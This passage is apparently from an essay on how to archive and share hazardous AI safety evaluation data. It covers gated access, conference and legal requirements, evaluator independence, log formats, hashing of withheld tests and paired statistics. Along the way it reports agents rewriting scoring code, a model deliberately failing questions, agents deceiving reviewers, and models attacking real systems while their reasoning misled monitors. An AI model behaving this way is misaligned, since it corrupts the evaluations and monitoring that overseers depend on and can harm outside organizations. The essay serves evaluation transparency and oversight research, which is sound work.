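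Requiring a senior post would also exclude many people who would want AI safety data, such as independent researchers and doctoral students. A hazard archive could accept other evidence of accountability, such as references or a record of relevant work, and examine more closely whether the applicant needs the dangerous part of the data. Someone checking whether a test was scored correctly may need only the grades and a sample of answers.

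dbGaP can approve tens of thousands of requests because a typical violation exposes a limited amount of data to someone who has no wish to hurt the participants. But a single leak of a method for making a weapon could be catastrophic. Suppose each approval carried a 0.1% chance of a leak, which is about dbGaP's rate of recorded violations of all kinds up to 2018. The chance of at least one leak would be 2% with 20 approvals and 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

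The 0.1% figure may overstate the rate of leaks, because most of dbGaP's recorded violations weren't leaks, or understate it, because some violations may have gone undetected. The number of approved users matters much more for hazardous data than for genomes, so an archive of hazardous data modeled on dbGaP should be far smaller and, where possible, let users work on the archive's computers. Asking users to delete their copies after a mistake, as NIH asked the 64 users to do, would achieve less, because someone who has understood a short protocol doesn't need the file.

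The threat of losing access gives scientists who depend on dbGaP good reason to follow its rules, but it won't deter someone planning an attack, who needs the data only once. Fines and criminal charges may deter people from selling or carelessly sharing hazardous material, but they can't repair the harm afterwards. A hazard archive therefore has to put more effort into deciding who gets access and less into the annual report.

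It may also be unwise for the archive to publish users' names. dbGaP does so, which lets participants see who is using their data and why. But criminals and foreign intelligence services could use a public list of everyone who holds the answers to a bioweapons test to decide whom to approach. The archive could instead give the names to a regulator or auditor and publish only the number of users, the types of institution they work for and their general purposes.

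A genome remains sensitive for a person's whole life and can reveal things about relatives after the person dies. Some hazards fade sooner, so IBBIS provides for declassification, although someone still has to decide when to use it. Reviewing restrictions every two years or so would make it harder for a hasty one to last as long as the restriction on pooled genetic results.

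## Who could require AI labs to deposit evaluation data

An archive for hazardous test data would stay mostly empty if labs had no reason to use it. Journals can require geneticists to deposit data because academics need papers to get jobs and grants. An AI company gets its money from customers and investors, and can publish on its own website.

Journals have some power over a company that wants a particular paper published, as *Science* had with Microsoft's protein paper. But editors who want a paper badly enough may give way, as *Science* did with Syngenta's rice genome.

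### The proposal for NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the main AI research conferences, and publishing there helps a researcher's career much as publishing in a leading journal does in genetics. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the conference should use this influence to require such standards. They argue that the safety claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest for others to reproduce.

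Their rule would cover papers arguing that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough to release, is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A benchmark score alone wouldn't count unless the authors drew such a conclusion from it. The rule would apply to a model of any size if the paper reported tests of abilities such as hacking or help with weapons, so a company couldn't avoid it by training a small but dangerous model.

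Authors would attach a claim inventory listing every such claim and the evidence needed to check it. They would state which model version they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards, and how uncertain the result is. They would also choose one of three disclosure tiers for each claim, and reviewers could challenge that choice.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
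| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, and the model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | The evidence to a panel or approved auditor; a summary and reasons for redactions to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for the restriction | Context only, never a case for releasing a model |

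Genetics has no equivalent of the last column. An editor who grants an exception under the Joint Data Archiving Policy can publish the paper's conclusions without weakening them. Under this proposal, a lab that shows its evidence to nobody can't use a NeurIPS paper to argue that its model is below a danger threshold, so labs would have less reason to exaggerate the hazard of sharing evidence.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that makes three claims. The main one is that safety training keeps a model below a weapons threshold on 2,400 private prompts. A panel reads the prompts and supports the claim, but notes that the grading model's scores differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of a sample. The second claim is based on public prompts that anyone can rerun. The third, that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents, may appear only as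 background.

In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to the form that authors already fill in. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review confidential evidence for at most five papers per cycle. Panelists would read the material in a secure environment run by a host such as a government AI institute. The host would log their access and forbid local copies. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with each paper.

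Each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time, for a total of 200 to 300 hours in the pilot. That seems manageable, but a single model report can cover dozens of tests. The pilot could show whether confidential review works, but it would leave nearly all current safety evaluations unexamined.

Penalties would start in the third year. Reviewers would first ask authors to improve a weak justification for secrecy. If authors refused to move to a more open tier, reviewers would treat the claim as weaker in their summary and the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. Authors who invoked the controlled tier in bad faith would have their paper rejected without a full review, and the senior organizers would take up the case.

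Parts of the proposal need more work. It says live tests of help with weapons may be too dangerous even for confidential review, yet its invented paper sends weapons prompts to the panel. If labs could usually withhold such evidence as too dangerous, reviewers would rarely see the evidence that matters most. The rules on who can join the panel also conflict. The main text admits only unaffiliated academics and government staff, but an appendix adds evaluators from groups such as METR, which depends on the labs for access to their models.

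### Whether labs need the conference

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that labs need NeurIPS. They say labs submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company website can't, and that regulators treat peer-reviewed findings differently. They also point out that model reports cite NeurIPS research and that the main methods for training models to behave well appeared at or around the conference.

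This is true of methods, but companies mostly don't use conference papers to make the claims that justify a release. The proposal's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The evidence on its safety consisted of Anthropic's technical report and risk assessment, and separate evaluations from two British institutes. None of these needed a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their rule covers only claims submitted for peer review.

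Timing weakens the reply further, because NeurIPS can't delay a product launch by holding back a paper. Conference review takes months, and customers would have been using the model for most of that time before reviewers asked for the transcripts.

NeurIPS has more power over individual researchers. Many researchers at AI companies want publications that will help them if they change employers, so they may press their managers to release enough data for a paper. Academics and nonprofits who write benchmarks need publications even more, and labs run many of their benchmarks. A NeurIPS rule could therefore make it normal to deposit benchmarks without changing model reports.

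NeurIPS has set much stricter data-sharing rules for dataset and benchmark papers than for ordinary papers. On the checklist for ordinary papers, authors state whether their data and code are open, but they may answer "no", and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. For the 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks track, authors had to make the data available when they submitted the paper, with metadata in a standard machine-readable format called Croissant, or risk rejection without review.

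Deposit is therefore close to mandatory for a dataset paper but only encouraged for a paper that reports a score on a private test, and encouragement had little effect in genetics. Even the stricter rule covers only the dataset and code, so authors can comply without depositing transcripts.

The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs many computer science conferences, lets authors show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it. It awards separate badges for materials that are publicly available, that reviewers have examined, and that others have used to confirm the results. Reviewer-only access would suit a harmless but commercially valuable test set well, though the badges are only an incentive and don't require authors to share anything.

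### Laws, codes and government tests

Governments can impose conditions on a company whether or not it wants a paper. Few of their current rules reach the evaluation record.

| Gate | Force | What the public gets | What a restricted reader gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports, summaries on internal use |
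| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar to the other two states | Evidence an auditor examines |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, tied to a binding law | At most a summary of the model report | Full report with sample transcripts |
| US testing agreements | Voluntary | Occasional reports, paused in June 2026 | Models to test |
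| AEF-1 standard | Voluntary | The conditions an evaluator worked under | Nothing further |

California's statute requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the redacted information for five years, so a later investigator could ask for it. However, they only have to keep what they cut from the published document, which would rarely have included transcripts even before redaction.

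The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about tests for third parties to replicate them, but this duty did not require them to share those records. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law.

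Illinois could go furthest of the three. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois act the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A careful auditor will want to see at least samples of the test questions and transcripts. But only the paid auditor sees that evidence, and other scientists see just the auditor's conclusion. Financial audits work in much the same way, though they rely on accounting standards that AI safety doesn't yet have.

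The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the only one of these that explicitly requires transcripts. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report that describes the tests, the scoring and the efforts to bring out the model's abilities. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Companies can remove sensitive commercial details from any published summary.

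Five samples will often miss a fault. If a leaked hint, like the one in OpenAI's protein test, affects 2% of a test's transcripts, five random transcripts have about a 10% chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). Officials would need about 150 for a 95% chance. The power to ask for more transcripts is therefore more useful than the five samples, if the Office has enough specialists to use it.

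In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government. It works through voluntary agreements, according to Tech Policy Press, so a developer can decline. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart. In September 2026, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

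The US government has shown that it can stop a release. Fortune (2026) reports that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. No journal has had that much power over a geneticist. However, the government used this power to improve security, which it could have done without any outside scientist seeing a transcript.

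Federal testing has also become less visible. The same month, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out an executive order, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Next Web describes how a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and planned to show the details only to participating companies.

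Some of this secrecy may be reasonable, because a detailed list of government tests could help a developer train for them or an attacker look for gaps. But this risk is a weak reason to hide the framework's general rules, because outsiders who don't know what the government asks for can't tell whether a company has provided it.

Congress could create a stronger requirement. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organizations to verify frontier developers' work. If developers needed such an organization's approval to release a model, the organization could require them to deposit an evaluation record, as journal editors require an accession number. A bill that required only a signed opinion would produce another summary without the underlying data.

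AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, on the minimum conditions under which they should work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers will see how much freedom the evaluator had, which helps them decide how far to trust a report whose data they can't examine.

### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

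Outside evaluators already see some of the data that nobody has to deposit, and how much of it they can share with others depends on their contracts. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

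Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed remedies included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The same people said both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

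According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, and that it reviews and approves reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it removes confidential details and that evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

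Anthropic's reply describes its conduct more accurately than its legal rights. It left METR's October review of its risk report intact, but it could have vetoed the review. OpenAI's practice also allows it to influence outside reviews. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and had access to more than a thousand logs. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

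The companies' worry about trade secrets is legitimate, because an evaluator who reads training records at one lab could be very useful to another. But someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's training method may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why its model cheats on tests. In that case, a rule that exempts all trade secrets would also exempt much of the evidence.

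In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. The published terms show what a company currently accepts voluntarily. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff will see selected private evaluations and many transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

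Transluce isn't taking payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also bars results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's restrictions affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so. An unredacted version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed but not object to a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but thinks OpenAI's program falls well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

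NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

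The arrangement is still an improvement for some purposes. Six people with four months and access to training data can ask follow-up questions and run new tests, so they could find faults that no reader of a public archive would. But they can't replace a deposited genetics dataset, which lets someone the original researchers have never met, and perhaps wouldn't have chosen, check the work years later.

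### Access and public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should not only get access but also publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard questions.

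Cotra gives three reasons for publishing safety evidence. First, competing labs learn about each other's safety practices mostly through public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward. Current documents are too vague to copy from. Second, scientists outside the industry need the evidence to take part in setting standards, and they gain much less from rapid progress than company staff do. Third, published evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

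The last reason is the most important for an archive, because labs choose their evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the evaluation was lenient or careful. Audits under the Illinois law would have the same problem.

Cotra also admits that METR doesn't fully meet this standard. Its report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on methods but didn't include the prompts or code METR used for the analysis. Cotra attributes such gaps to limited staff time and the need for redactions, and says a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as METR can. But readers can't check whether the logs METR chose were representative, even if they can follow the argument. Most of the data behind the report remain unavailable by the genetics definition.

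Views differ on what evaluators should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Cotra thinks most company claims are still too vague for that, and would prefer that evaluators pursue their own questions and publish what they find. The NeurIPS claim inventory could help, because a company that had to state exactly which model it tested and what evidence would support its claim would give evaluators something to check.

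GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That schedule would suit models that companies replace every few months. But frequent reports can still leave out the evidence, a problem reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz points out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, nobody outside those labs could have reproduced or verified what had happened.

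### What employees are free to share

Many AI safety researchers come from universities and probably share geneticists' nearly universal view that scientists should make their data available. They could usually act on that view at a university, but at a company the employer normally owns the transcripts and decides whether to release them. Researchers can argue for a release, but anyone who uploads the transcripts without permission risks dismissal and a lawsuit.

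The limits on sharing information can be uncertain even for people whose work involves outside evaluators, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

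The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a message to an evaluator can concern safety and also break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, other employees now have reason to be cautious about what they tell evaluators, which makes on-site evaluators less useful.

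The law offers limited protection to employees who share evaluation data. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to deal with it. An employee who gives ordinary test transcripts to an outside evaluator doesn't obviously qualify. Most evaluation data reveal no violation, so whistleblower protection would seldom apply.

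Under the rules for OpenAI's new assessments, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects readers from gossip and the company from careless remarks, but it also gives managers a say over which of their employees' observations become public.

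Journals that require geneticists to deposit data specify what to deposit and where, so geneticists don't have to guess. An AI company could similarly list, before an evaluation begins, which records its staff may give to which evaluators and who decides doubtful cases. Employees could then share a transcript covered by the list without first working out whether their managers would object.

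## Evaluation records that leave out the hazardous content

Any rule about which evaluation records developers must share needs a common format for those records. DNA databases have had one since the 1980s. AI evaluators mostly save results in whatever form their own software produces, which can make two scores on the same test impossible to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same well-known general-knowledge test, from evaluators who used different testing software.

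### Shared formats for results

Every Eval Ever is a format for evaluation records and a public database of them. Each record has a summary file that lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. Contributors can add a second file with one line per question or task, which can hold the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer, and the score. For agents, it can also hold every tool call.

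Separating the summary from the item-level file suits dangerous tests, because some parts of a record are much more hazardous than others. An owner could publish the summary and restrict the file. The summary has fields for the file's location, its number of rows and its checksum, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Software automatically converts the output of three common testing programs. Contributors can also leave out most fields, which helps the database grow but leaves many records incomplete. Over 98% of results omit the service or machine that ran the model. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

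None of the 25 most common benchmarks in the database is a dedicated safety test. These account for only about a quarter of the results, so the other benchmarks may include safety tests, but the database mainly records general ability.

There is some evidence that item-level files are useful. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public tests and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. On one test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. On another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure. A reader with only the total scores would have seen that they differed but not why.

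Other projects have used the database, including a study of benchmarks on which models score near the maximum. But that study shares several contributors with Every Eval Ever, so there is little sign yet that people outside the group are reusing the data.

The same is true of Evaluation Cards, a website built on the database. It adds benchmark descriptions and model details, and flags missing settings, thin documentation, results from only one source and scores that may not be comparable. Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the site in *EVALUATION CARDS* to examine about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

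They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length, so the standard was easy to meet. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6%.

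The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. That figure is probably too low, because the site had found ready-made descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some of the others may have good documentation that the software didn't collect.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Results that come only from the developer appear to be rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than in other areas, such as tests of agents (15.1%). But the site draws on leaderboards, papers and community contributions, so it probably misses many private tests that appear only in model reports.

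### Errors that only logs reveal

The case for keeping item-level files is strongest for AI agents, which may take thousands of steps before they pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of public agent logs and collected similar findings from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. (A log here is the same thing as a transcript.)

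| Problem | What the logs showed | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up answers | Agents found solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts | Too high |
| Tampering | Agents rewrote the scoring code to report success | Too high |
| Deliberate failure | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty | Too low |
| Faulty grading | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% | Too low |
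| Refusals | Models declined tasks, and evaluators counted this as inability | Too low |
| Costly mistakes | Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the right amount | Same as for a harmless failure |

The team's main case is the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. An agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on all five attempts. AI judges and then people reviewed the logs and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent was supposed to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

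Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Half of the tasks were faulty, so these figures imply that agents reliably completed only about 1.6% of the faulty ones (the average of 40.0 and 1.6 is 20.8).

Some of the increase could come from how the team found the faults. The team started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard but fair tasks would also raise the average. But people checked each task by hand, and another group had already found many of the same faults, so most of the faults are probably real.

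The logs also showed that customers who argued with the agent were roughly four times as likely to talk it into breaking the airline's policy when it ran on GPT-4 Turbo as when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models had about the same score.

Kirgis and colleagues want developers and benchmark creators to release logs by default, with redaction and gated access where necessary. They expect objections about contamination, trade secrets and privacy, which they think these two measures can address. They say little about hazardous content, which would need much stricter vetting than a trade secret. Several of them work at organizations that make software for analyzing logs, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. But much of their evidence comes from public logs, which anyone can check.

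An evaluation log can omit information that a reader needs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes scoring logs on whether someone could use them to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. That might require knowing what the agent was permitted to do and what information its monitor had. On a scale from 0 to 1, four sets of logs scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none contained enough to replay a decision under different conditions. This was a very small trial, and nobody has established what score is good enough. Still, evaluators have to decide what to record before a test starts, because they may not be able to recover it later.

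### Public and gated collections of transcripts

Several leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish logs with their scores. Researchers also release large collections of logs. *AuditRepairBench*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), covers 96,000 runs of agents that repair code, and its smaller version takes up 42 gigabytes. Publishing logs on a large scale is therefore practical, but these collections don't show how to publish dangerous logs, because a transcript of an agent fixing an ordinary bug is usually harmless.

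One gated release is closer to what a safety evaluator would need. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether AI agents could persuade, deceive or threaten other agents into approving requests that they should reject. The code, test environments and prompts are public, but the transcripts are in a gated dataset on Hugging Face, with instructions for rerunning the scoring. Four of the study's five environments produced 54,489 dialogues, of which 52,381 were usable.

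The headline results are hard to interpret without the transcripts. When the researchers told an agent to persuade a reviewer without making anything up, approvals rose by about 19 percentage points. But 57% of the "persuasion" transcripts contained a false claim, so some of that increase came from deception.

Even the 57% depends on how Smith and colleagues defined a false claim. They counted a claim as false only if it contradicted the documents in the scenario. They then looked at 30 code-review approvals from the deception tests, all scored as containing no false claim. Of these, 24 relied at least partly on statements about the software's deployment that no document covered. Someone who thinks those statements should count as deception can apply for the transcripts and rescore them.

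The gate is fairly weak because the transcripts' Creative Commons license (CC BY 4.0) lets anyone who obtains them pass them on, provided they give credit. The gate can still record who has downloaded the data and keep out web scrapers collecting training data. That is probably enough for dialogues about meeting times and privacy policies, but for transcripts about making a weapon, the owner would need a binding agreement from recipients not to share them.

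### Searching old transcripts

Evaluators can use saved transcripts to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the test ran. For example, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases of Claude getting into real computer systems. If it had deleted its transcripts after recording the scores, it would have missed the January incident that was discovered only in August.

The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again.

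The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A search that detected 70% of incidents would still have a 24% chance of catching all four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that the model was in a simulation. The search did catch that incident, but a similar argument in another transcript might have misled the Claude that reviewed it.

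The transcripts also allowed an experiment that changed Anthropic's explanation and would have been impossible with only a score or a summary. In July the company suggested Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Staff later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

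Outsiders couldn't run the search because Anthropic holds the transcripts. It has published the transcript from the most serious incident and given METR wide access to others for an initial eight weeks. Everyone else has to trust the company that there were only four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other labs to carry out similar reviews, which would be worthwhile but have the same limitation.

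### A sample entry for a withheld test

An owner who can't release a test can still publish an entry describing it, much as dbGaP has a public page for each study whose data it restricts. The table shows what an entry might contain, using an invented biology test and two invented models, A and B.

| Field | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier and version | EVAL-004217.v2 |
| Salted hash | A 64-character SHA-256 code, which the archive recorded on 2 March 2026 |
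| Number of items | 200 short-answer questions |
| Topics | Laboratory methods (120), troubleshooting (80) |
| Validation | Three virologists answered each question separately; the owner dropped 31 on which they disagreed |
| Human baseline | 24 biologists with PhDs, using the internet, averaged 41% |
| Model settings | Exact versions of A and B, safeguards off, no web access, one attempt per question |
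| Item-level scores | A file listing each question's number and whether each model got it right, without the text |
| Transcripts | 400, which the owner will keep until 2036 |
| Reason for restriction | Hazard (answers contain unpublished know-how) and contamination |
| Access route | Apply to an independent committee, which replies within 30 days; approved readers use the archive's computers |
| Review date | 1 March 2028 |

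The owner would already have most of this information, so the entry should take little extra work. The topics have to be broad, because a precise list could show readers which steps experts consider difficult. The question numbers should be in random order, and they should stay the same for every model so that readers can compare models tested years apart. If the owner corrects a question, the test needs a new version number and a new hash.

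Listing hazard and contamination as separate reasons makes the review more useful, because one can lapse before the other. An entry marked only "sensitive" would give reviewers nothing specific to reconsider.

### What the hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and constructing another file with the same code should be practically impossible. A test's owner can therefore publish the code to commit to one exact version of the test without revealing any of it.

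Before hashing, the owner adds a salt, a long random string that stays secret. Without a salt, anyone who can guess the contents can check the guess, which is a serious problem if the owner hashes short items separately. For example, if an answer is one of the letters A to D, a reader can hash all four and see which code matches. With a salt, the reader would also have to guess the random string.

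Suppose an auditor gets the file and the salt in 2028, computes the hash again, and compares it with the one in the archive. If the two hashes match, the file is the one the owner had in March 2026. The owner can't have replaced difficult questions with easy ones since then, or removed those that made a model look dangerous. The archive has to record the date itself, because an owner could backdate a hash on its own website.

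Hashing each question separately, with its own salt, would also let the owner later publish the harmless questions and their salts while keeping the other questions secret. Readers could then confirm that the published questions were in the original test.

A matching hash doesn't show that the questions are good, that the answers are correct, or that the questions never leaked. It also doesn't show that anyone gave the test to the model or that the scores are accurate. An owner could register ten versions of a test and report only the one with the best results. The archive could reveal this by listing everything an owner has registered. The owner could also hash the scores and transcripts as soon as the test ends, which would expose any later edits.

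### Comparing two models on hidden questions

Item-level scores can settle a comparison that totals leave open. Suppose model A gets 120 of the 200 hidden questions right (60%) and model B gets 132 (66%). A reader with only the totals might treat them as two independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) ≈ 0.048

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.4 points. The difference is 6 points ± 9.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

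But the samples aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or difficult for both, and these reveal nothing about which model is better. The item-level file lets readers set them aside:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| A wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Only A got 8 questions right, and only B got 20 right. If *b* and *c* are these two numbers and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error is

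√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n = √(28 − 0.72) / 200 ≈ 0.026

The margin falls to 5.1 points. The interval, 0.9 to 11.1 points, now excludes zero, so B is probably better at questions of this kind. An exact test on the 28 questions where the models differed supports this (p ≈ 0.04).

Readers couldn't have worked this out from the totals. The margin would have been only 3.3 points if B had correctly answered every question that A did, plus 12 more, and 11.9 points if the models' correct answers had overlapped as little as possible.

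The calculation assumes that the questions are independent evidence. If 15 of the 20 that only B got right were about the same procedure, B might simply be better at that procedure, and the true uncertainty would be larger. Each model also had only one attempt per question, and another run might give different results.

If the owner publishes the full file rather than just the four counts in the table, readers can compare any two models that have taken the test, including ones released later. They can also look for suspicious questions, such as those that weak models answer correctly and strong models get wrong. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar pattern to decide which airline tasks to examine first.

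### Checking the questions themselves

Unusual scores can suggest that a question is faulty, but someone has to read the question to find out. If every model fails question 57, the question may be very difficult or its answer key may be wrong, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. An entry for the airline test could have had a valid hash, a clear description and complete item-level scores, even though half of the tasks were faulty.

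Readers also can't judge from an entry whether the questions test what they are supposed to. The answers might all be in a standard textbook, in which case a high score is weak evidence of danger and the restriction may be unnecessary. If people graded the answers, readers can't check whether the grading was too strict.

The holder of a hidden test can make it more useful by running models on the questions and returning only the scores. Researchers can then compare a new model with older ones without the developer receiving a copy of the test. SecureBio does something like this when it tests other companies' models on its own virology problems.

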